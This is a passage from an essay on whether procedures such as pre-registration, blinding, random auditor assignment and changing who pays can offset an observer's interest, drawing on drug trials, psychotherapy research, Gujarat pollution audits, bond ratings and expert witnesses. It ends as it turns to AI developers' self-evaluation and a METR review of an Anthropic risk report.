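*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to prove the value of pre-registration. It described how four laboratories produced 16 new findings using large samples, pre-registration and open methods, and then tried to replicate one another's work. The paper reported that 86 per cent of the replications succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects, and attributed this to the methods used. Several of its authors were prominent advocates of pre-registration, including Brian Nosek, who co-founded the organisation behind psychology's main registry, and Leif Nelson, one of the three psychologists who had simulated the effects of flexible analysis.

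Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the paper with the project's registered documents. The laboratories had registered the individual experiments, but nobody had registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. That claim also depended on choices, such as what to count as a successful replication. The project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way, so its design gave only weak support to a claim about causes.

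*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation. The investigation lasted more than seven months, according to Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which lists the false statements about pre-registration, misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the project as a whole as pre-registered, but they disputed the other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

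The retraction leaves open whether the 16 findings are sound. These authors knew more about flexible analysis than almost anyone, but they had a favourite theory at stake, and their paper claimed a plan that did not exist. The paper still passed peer review. The registry was useful because outsiders could compare it with the published claims.

*its ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses a psychology article whose abstract called the study pre-registered, although the evidence it offered did not come from the registered analysis. The journal published the article anyway, but readers spotted the mismatch because the plan was public.

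### Who writes the plan

Pre-registration therefore limits analysis and reporting only when somebody compares the plan with the paper, knows enough to see what changed, and can get the journal to act. The comparison is slow and brings little reward. It can also be inconclusive. One trial that Goldacre and colleagues examined had three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A registry records when a researcher filed the plan, but it cannot prove that he had not already looked at the data.

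Even a precise plan that everyone follows reflects its author's judgements. If all 73 teams in the immigration study had registered their analyses in advance, none could have changed its method because it disliked the result. But the teams would have registered different methods, so their results might have varied almost as widely as they did.

Whoever writes the plan usually has an interest in the result. A drug company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak rival treatment, then follow the plan exactly. AI developers likewise write the capability thresholds they announce in advance.

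## Does the observer's interest still show when the procedures are followed?

Drug companies profit from favorable results. They also run some of the most carefully blinded trials in medicine, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. If blinding and registration can replace detachment, a comparison of two drugs should give the same result whoever pays for it.

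### Better blinding and better results for the sponsor

The broadest evidence is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. They combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

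Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies with other funding to find that the sponsor's product worked (uncertainty range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 studies with other funding were favourable on each measure, about 64 in every 100 company-funded studies would find that the product worked and about 67 would reach a favourable conclusion.

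Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely as other studies to have satisfactory blinding, so poor blinding does not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues also found no difference between the two groups of studies in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the next patient's group, kept track of people who left, or selected outcomes to report. These are the main items on the standard checklists for risk of bias. A trial can do well on such a checklist even if its question was unfair, because the checklist covers only whether the trial answered that question soundly.

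Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these biases, and she wanted the checklists to take funding into account. Doing so would penalise some honest trials. It would also mean accepting that readers still need to know the observer's interest after checking his procedures.

The same pattern appears in research on artificial sweeteners. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of four reviews funded by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the checklist did not distinguish the two groups. Four reviews are too few to estimate the size of the difference. The pattern is not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised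 controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found an association and six did not.

Cochrane's reviewers concluded that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. Their comparison doesn't establish that sponsorship is the cause, because companies and public funders may test different drugs.

### Three drugs that beat one another

Trials that compare the same drugs under different sponsors are more revealing. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with one another. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", hid the doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed every time, and in 27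 of 30 company-funded trials they chose the sponsor's drug.

The published results therefore formed the circle in the paper's title, with olanzapine better than risperidone, risperidone better than quetiapine, and quetiapine better than olanzapine. This could not happen if all the trials had measured the same thing fairly. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and ranked olanzapine first of the three, risperidone second and quetiapine last. Pooling does not necessarily remove the sponsors' influence, since a company that ran more trials would have more weight in the average. But at least one set of sponsored results was probably misleading.

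Heres and colleagues then looked for features of the trials that could have helped the sponsor. All the problems they found could occur even when assessors did not know which drug a patient was taking.

Most of them concerned the choice of question, and dose is the clearest example. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without working better. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials. Competing manufacturers consistently gave risperidone at higher doses, and several allowed 10 or 12 milligrams. In other trials, where olanzapine was the rival drug, researchers stopped at 15 milligrams, although 20 was considered the most effective dose.

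The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Doctors had been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when some newer drugs were tested against it, so a trial could enrol people risperidone had already failed to help. Randomisation would divide these people evenly between the groups, but only those assigned to risperidone would get a drug that had not worked for them before. Few reports stated whether the researchers had excluded such people.

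A sponsor can also choose an outcome on which its drug is almost certain to do better. The maker of a drug known to cause little weight gain, for example, can compare weight gain on it with weight gain on a drug known to cause a lot. A short trial can favor olanzapine over risperidone, because olanzapine can start at a full dose. Doctors have to increase the dose of risperidone gradually, so the trial may end before it has had its full effect.

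Interest can affect the analysis through how researchers define equivalence. Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and the researchers must decide how much worse is acceptable. In two trials the threshold was just over 60 per cent of the existing drug's effect. If the existing drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug could pass when the data ruled out a reduction of less than about 12 points. Pre-registration would stop a company from relaxing that threshold after seeing the data, but it would not make the threshold reasonable.

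Researchers also have to decide how to count patients who drop out. They can use each patient's last recorded score or analyse only those still in the trial. One report emphasised the second analysis after the first had found no significant difference. A registered plan would have made this shift in emphasis easier to notice.

Some reports described in detail the results that favoured the sponsor, and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end or left them out. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences with different lead authors, which could make one trial look like several.

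Heres and colleagues admitted they could not prove that any of these features had changed a result, because that would have required running the trial again without the suspected flaw. The two authors who searched for flaws knew who had funded each trial and looked only for ones that favoured the sponsor, so their list can't show how often a flaw worked against it. They thought most of the problems were subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. One of their remedies was to ask the rival manufacturer to suggest the dose for its own drug. This applies the idea behind adversarial collaboration to a single decision and would take few resources.

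### Do companies simply know which drugs work?

The main defence of sponsored trials is that companies choose their drugs well. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, a review of publicly funded British trials, suggests that companies' trials might succeed more often because companies invest heavily in developing a drug and know more about it before the trial. A large trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company has good reason to drop a weak drug early. Its trials could then succeed more often even if all of them were fair.

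Trials that compare the same two drugs but have different sponsors can test this explanation. If companies are only choosing drugs that work better, a drug's advantage over a given rival should not depend on who funded the trial. Oostrom (2024) made this comparison in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, using 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

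One of her examples is Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth. It was more effective than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Another is paroxetine. In trials sponsored by its maker, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to a placebo, compared with 25 and 23 per cent in the other trials.

Across all the drugs, sponsorship increased a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The effect was 0.25 when Oostrom compared only trials funded by different companies with opposing interests.

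The defence is partly right, because Oostrom found that companies did tend to test more effective drugs, although they also tended to choose weaker ones for comparison. Broad comparisons such as Cochrane's do not separate these choices from any effect of sponsorship on the result. But a company's skill at picking good drugs cannot explain why the same drug did better against the same rival when its maker paid for the trial.

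### Biased evidence from fair trials

Oostrom attributes most of the effect to companies being less likely to publish trials in which their drug did badly. Suppose two companies with equally good drugs each run ten fair trials comparing them, and by chance each drug wins five trials in each set. If both companies publish only their wins, each company's articles will favor its own drug. Every published trial may have followed the rules, and no reader could find a fault by examining any one of them.

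In Oostrom's data, sponsored drugs that did well were more likely to appear in published trials, but she found no clear relationship between results and publication for unsponsored drugs. She used results from 77 unpublished trials to estimate how the sponsorship effect would change if readers could see every trial. If each of those 77 represented four trials that companies had run, the effect would fall by about half. If every trial in her sample, published or not, represented four, it would fall by about 90 per cent. These estimates are very uncertain because nobody knows whether the trials she could not find had similar results.

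She found little sign that sponsors had gained an advantage through the trial's length, its size, the starting dose, or the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. She estimated that these features explained 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect, but the range of uncertainty extended to 45 per cent. Her data also lacked some of the features that worried Heres and colleagues, such as whether patients had already failed to respond to the rival drug. She used the same standard outcome for all the trials of each type of drug, deliberately excluding any advantage a sponsor gained by emphasising a different one. For antipsychotics alone, which Heres and colleagues studied, the sponsorship effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Her results therefore show how important missing trials can be, but do not show that sponsors' designs were fair.

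If hidden trials caused most of the problem, registration should reduce it, because a registry makes a trial's existence public. Oostrom estimated a sponsorship effect of 0.22 before 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards. For registered trials, her estimate was almost zero. This is the best evidence that procedures can replace detachment, since it suggests that a party with a large financial interest can produce roughly unbiased comparisons when it follows both procedures. But only 12 per cent of her sample was registered, and rules on reporting results changed during the same period. Registration also did not guarantee publication. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010, her sample contained results for only 23 per cent.

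The registered heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin counted are also encouraging, since companies supported nearly all of them and very few succeeded. But a public institute was directly involved in most of them, so the companies may have had less control over the design than in their own trials.

Among recent highly cited trials, there is no sign that making the protocol public led to fewer results in the sponsor's favour. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92 per cent). Among all 409 trials with some industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of those with the full protocol available and 84 per cent of those without it. These figures do not prove bias, because doctors probably cite successful trials more often and some of the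 drugs may be excellent. They also do not contradict Oostrom, who compared trials of the same drugs.

### When no trials are missing

In 2004, to settle a lawsuit brought by the State of New York, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to put the results of all its trials online, which made it possible to study them without the problem of missing results. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, compared the company's 40 large cancer trials with 77 run by a publicly funded Canadian group, including unpublished trials from both.

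The new treatment was significantly better in 42 per cent of the company's comparisons and 25 per cent of the public group's. Hidden failures could not explain this difference, but the groups' choice of questions might. About three-quarters of the company's comparisons tested drugs for nausea and vomiting, compared with 17 per cent of the public group's. Survival was the primary outcome in 6 per cent of the company's comparisons and 48 per cent of the public group's. The results were similar when the questions were similar: new anti-nausea drugs reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 48 per cent in the company's trials and 45 per cent in the public ones, and the average effect on survival was the same in both. These comparisons involve few trials, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

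It isn't dishonest for a company to test anti-nausea drugs, which matter a great deal to people having chemotherapy. But a reader who compared only the success rates might conclude that the company was better at treating cancer, when it had mostly run trials that were more likely to succeed.

Blinding the assessors and registering the outcomes does not prevent a researcher from describing a small benefit enthusiastically. Investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80 per cent of the company's comparisons, nearly twice the share with significant results. But the public group's investigators were almost as generous, judging it superior in 44 per cent of comparisons when 25 per cent had significant results. They may sometimes have been right, since a treatment that works no better can still be preferable if it does less harm. Cochrane's reviewers did find that conclusions agreed with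 results less often in sponsored studies, by a ratio of 0.83, though only six papers had examined this.

### Belief in a therapy

An observer can have an interest without being paid. Many researchers who compare psychotherapies have trained in one of them, and some invented one. Psychologists call a researcher's attachment to a therapy "allegiance".

Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, examined 29 studies comparing treatments. They measured researchers' allegiance from their publications, ratings by colleagues who knew them well, and self-ratings. Together, the three measures explained 69 per cent of the variation in which treatment did better.

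Later work suggests a much smaller association. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in outcome. The correlation also varied with the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

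As with drug companies, the cause is disputed. Researchers may favour a therapy because it works better, in which case allegiance would predict the results without affecting them. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this with 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that they considered equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12 per cent of the variation.

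This counts against the idea that researchers simply back the better therapy, but the test has two weaknesses. It assumes that the therapies really are equal. It also relies on allegiance as the reviewers measured it from the research reports, so a researcher who became enthusiastic because of his results could look as though he had favoured the therapy from the start. Recording each researcher's preference before the study would remove the second problem. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* rightly distinguishes a possible confounding factor from a proven cause. The effect is also inconsistent. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* examined humanistic therapies and found that allegiance made a difference to one of four outcomes at the end of treatment and to symptoms at follow-up.

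Allegiance could affect a study at the same points as money. A researcher might compare his therapy with a weak version of another, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* also notes that therapists know which treatment they are delivering, and that those who give the rival treatment may be badly trained or unenthusiastic. Using the same therapists for both treatments controls for differences in their general skill, but they may prefer one of the treatments, as Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2012) note in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*

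If therapists are better at delivering the treatment the researcher favours, patients who receive it may really recover more. An interviewer who did not know which therapy each patient had received would record the difference accurately, and a pre-registered analysis would confirm it. The mistake would be to credit the therapy itself with an effect of the researcher's enthusiasm. This is closer to Wiener's problem than to Spencer's, because the observer has changed what he is measuring. Blinding the interviewer cannot correct it, but supporters of each therapy could train and supervise the therapists who deliver it, so that each treatment had someone who wanted it to succeed.

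## Do outside reviewers stay independent of those who pay them?

A reviewer from outside an organisation need not share its loyalties, but the organisation usually chooses him, pays him and decides whether to hire him again. A reviewer hired this way is not independent, because independence means that the assessed party does not control his payment, selection, access, methods or publication. Sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor, but a sponsor is testing its own product. An auditor might better resist pressure from whoever pays him, because his job is to check someone else's claims. The most direct test of this comes from factories in India.

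### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Under safeguards the court added, the regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose his certificate. But while preparing *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues heard from the regulator, the auditors and the plants that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,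 while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

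1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever he reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

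Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. The approximate results across all pollutants were as follows.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
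| Engineers' readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The 29-point difference nearly disappeared even though auditors still arranged their visits in advance. This suggests that little of it came from auditors honestly reporting on plants that ran their filters properly only for the visit.

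The readings also suggest that auditors made numbers up. Under the old rules, 73 per cent of their readings for dust and soot from boilers fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who wanted only to help his client would have had no reason to hide a very low reading, but writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring. The new rules did not end the practice, since 39 per cent of auditors' readings for dust and soot still fell in that range, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

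Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when a plant was under the new rules. The experiment therefore worked by changing how honestly firms reported rather than by recruiting more honest auditors, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace detachment with procedures. The evidence is less precise when the within-firm comparison uses the gap between auditors' and engineers' readings, because fewer plants had both.

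### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants under both systems, whether or not they had filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

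Almost all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when the reading was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, so the audits changed behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

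### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. It also cannot separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of how much they were paid, which was nearly double the usual price. Better-paid auditors have more to lose if the regulator bars them, and they can afford to take the measurements.

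Auditors reported higher pollution under the new rules from the first season, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other changes had some effect on their own. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at those plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests that accuracy pay helped too, though something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if engineers had recently re-measured one of their other clients, perhaps because the firms realised that checks could happen anywhere.

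Duflo and colleagues think that the changes depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if engineers sometimes checked the readings. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to do the work. Without checks, auditors would have kept the extra pay or passed it back to the client. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is not experimental evidence, and another state that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes could not count on the same result.

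The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the auditors might have colluded with the engineers. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, a problem that an independent auditor cannot fix.

### When Standard & Poor's changed its customers

Bond ratings are a case where mainly the payer changed. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a company that issues bonds pays less interest if its rating is high. The two leading American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged the investors who used their ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

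Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors were paying it, but the difference disappeared once issuers were paying both agencies. A general improvement in bond quality would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too. Jiang and colleagues (2011), in a summary of the work, put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise was worth about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

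S&P might have changed in other ways in 1974, since nobody assigned its new business model at random. But its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided that its standards were too strict, the ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

The study shows that the ratings moved towards the interests of the new payer, but not whether they became less accurate. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends payment by issuers as the less biased system. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is weak evidence against inflated ratings, because if an agency raised every rating by one step, the safer securities would still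 have the higher ratings, but investors would underestimate the risk of all of them.

A better argument against going back to the old system is that investors have interests too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so these investors gain when a risky, high-yield bond gets a good rating. This is a single draft paper about one agency, but if its finding is right, having a different interested party pay changes the direction of the bias without removing it. By contrast, the fund that paid Gujarat's auditors had nothing to gain from a plant passing or failing.

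### Experts who thought they had a side

The plants in Gujarat and the issuers of bonds could hire someone else if they disliked a report. Expert witnesses are a useful comparison because researchers have separated the effect of working for someone from the effect of being chosen by them.

In American trials, each side usually hires its own experts. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes three ways their testimony can come to favour that side. An expert may knowingly say what the client wants, lean that way unconsciously out of team loyalty, or sincerely hold an unusual view that suits the client, who hired him because of it. Court records cannot show which of these has happened. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that lawyers look for experts they have reason to believe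 will agree with them.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues report paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

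The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 80 per cent of the prosecution's experts would have rated that offender as riskier than the average defence expert did. Other differences were smaller, and the researchers claim only that some experts show the effect, which they call adversarial allegiance. The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the differences did not come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. In a real case, such choices would probably widen the gap. The result also shows that even a standard scoring procedure can leave plenty of room for the user's loyalties to affect the score.

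Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but the experts still did not think they were biased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist who commented on the study, said that his colleagues "truly believe" that their opinions do not depend on who hired them.

### How an honest auditor drifts

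The experts' sincerity fits a theory about accountants from *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). American law requires publicly traded companies to hire outside auditors to check their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many people asked how its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could have approved its accounts. Moore and colleagues proposed that most professionals with a conflict of interest slant their conclusions gradually, under pressures they do not notice. They called this moral seduction and thought it a mistake to look mainly for corrupt individuals.

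They illustrate it with an auditor who goes wrong over four years. In the first year, his client uses an accounting practice that the rules barely allow, and he decides not to insist on a change. The next year, the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow. Objecting now would raise the question of why he accepted something so similar before, so he lets it pass. In the third year, he approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit, because the alternative is to admit two years of mistakes. By the fourth year, he and the client are hiding what they have done. Each decision is only a little worse than the one before, so he never chooses between honesty and fraud.

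Several things make it easier for an auditor to side with the client. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, even when they are trying to be fair. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor is mostly asked to approve accounts the client has prepared. An AI evaluator who only reviews a developer's own report is in much the same position. An auditor who objects would also lose money and goodwill immediately, while the penalty for siding with the client is uncertain and may be years away.

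Moore and colleagues offer the four-year story about Andersen only as a hypothesis. Support for the theory comes mostly from laboratory studies of its parts. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes a set of experiments in which affiliation with an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been trying to please somebody, their private judgements should have been more accurate.

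That result can be reconciled with the Gujarat experiment, where paying auditors for accuracy apparently helped, because the experiment is good evidence about deliberate misreporting and weaker evidence about moral seduction. An auditor who reports a reading he never took knows what he is doing and can stop when the incentives change, whereas someone who sincerely believes his biased judgement sees nothing to correct. For unconscious bias, preventing the attachment probably makes more sense than rewarding accuracy after it has formed.

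### Why disclosure may not help

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by making the professional disclose it. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed to ban accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited. By 1999 the largest firms made 70 per cent of their profits from consulting and similar work, and they lobbied hard against the ban. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for each kind of work, not long before Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed.

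People who rely on disclosure assume that readers will know how much to discount what they read. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that advice influences people even when they know the adviser is trying to manipulate them and they try to resist. Disclosure can also make the advice worse. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew about their conflict of interest. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning, or they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

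Disclosing conflicts of interest is still useful. Researchers could discover that drug trial results favoured the sponsors only because they knew who had funded each trial. But they had to compare many trials to find this, which a person reading one audit or one expert's report cannot do.

### Does a good name keep auditors honest?

The main argument for letting the assessed party pay is that auditors depend on their credibility. A clean report from a firm known to approve everything is worthless, so a firm has reason to protect its reputation even if it loses a client. Large firms have the most to lose, and shareholders can sue an auditor who misleads them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the American accountants' professional body accepted that auditors are under pressure but maintained that they can be independent enough for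 readers to rely on them.

Evidence from Gujarat partly supports this argument. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms that worked for plants under the old rules. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the engineers measured, seven by a statistically significant amount. But a few firms were accurate and stayed in business. They seem to have earned slightly more than the others, though with only 17 firms this could be chance. The regulator also imposed fewer costly penalties on their clients. The researchers' explanation is that relatively clean plants hired auditors with good reputations to convince the regulator that the plants were clean.

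But dirtier plants wanted a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency also attracted clients. The head of the regulator said that his board could tell good auditors from bad ones, so the reports' readers were well informed, as the argument requires. Most of the auditors still understated pollution, even though the regulator could also take away a dishonest auditor's certificate.

Concern for reputation might restrain auditors more in a market with a few famous firms, but it was not enough at Andersen, which was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and did not survive the Enron scandal. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled the group's advice on Enron. Moore and colleagues point out that a partner's career may depend on one client even if the firm's survival does not. The threat of lawsuits had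 also weakened. A 1995 law, passed with the accounting industry's support, generally limited what an auditor who shared the blame for a fraud had to pay to his own share of the losses. Before that, he could have had to pay for all of them.

Andersen is one dramatic case, and most audits do not end in scandal. Research is inconclusive on whether larger accounting firms resist pressure from clients better, and on whether consulting fees bias audits. S&P also had a famous name and few rivals. Its ratings still rose when issuers began to pay, but by a fifth of a category on average and only for some bonds. Reputation may have kept the increase that small. The evidence suggests that a good reputation limits how far a reviewer will go to please a client but does not make the reviewer neutral.

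### Who selects, who pays and who re-checks

The evidence is strongest on payment. S&P's ratings shifted in issuers' favour when issuers became its customers, and forensic experts' opinions shifted towards whichever side they thought had hired them. Having someone else pay helps only if that person does not also want a particular answer. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal for companies to insure themselves against lawsuits over false accounts and let the insurer hire the auditor. The insurer would then lose money if the auditor missed something.

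No study here isolates the effect of who chooses the auditor, but there are good reasons not to leave that choice to the party being assessed. Gujarat's old rules made plants change audit firms after three years, and the plants could then pick another lenient one. Moore and colleagues also recommend changing firms regularly, and would give the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's board rather than to the managers whose work is under review. This protects independence less than random assignment would, because the board is also part of the company.

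They would also bar companies from dismissing an auditor mid-term, and bar auditors from taking jobs with the companies they audit. These rules are based on the theory and on some studies in which audits got worse the longer an auditor worked for the same client. Medieval Italian cities limited the podestà's term for a similar reason. Critics reply that a new auditor doesn't know the client's business. Research on compulsory rotation has produced mixed results.

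Repeat measurement is the most useful of the three safeguards when it is possible, because it can expose a biased reviewer whatever caused the bias. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same outlet a few days later and take another sample. A court has no comparable way to check the risk that a particular offender will commit another crime. It could have a second psychologist score the file without knowing which side had asked, but if the two scores differed, the court would still have to decide which to believe.

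## How well have AI developers evaluated themselves?

Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer the way the engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor, by going back to the same chimney, because the developer has the models and test results, and employs the staff who know how well the models work. Most public information about the risks of AI has come from the companies themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This information comes from self-evaluation, a developer's own assessment of its systems' capabilities, risks or safeguards.

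Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent much of 2026 trying to establish whether AI was speeding up its research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could become dangerous before the developer has safeguards ready. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's answer twice that year, first from documents and later with access to internal data.

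### A survey of sixteen employees

In its Risk Report for February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

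Anthropic's models had already reached the top scores on most of the tests it used to measure this ability, so the first step of the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR analysed the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

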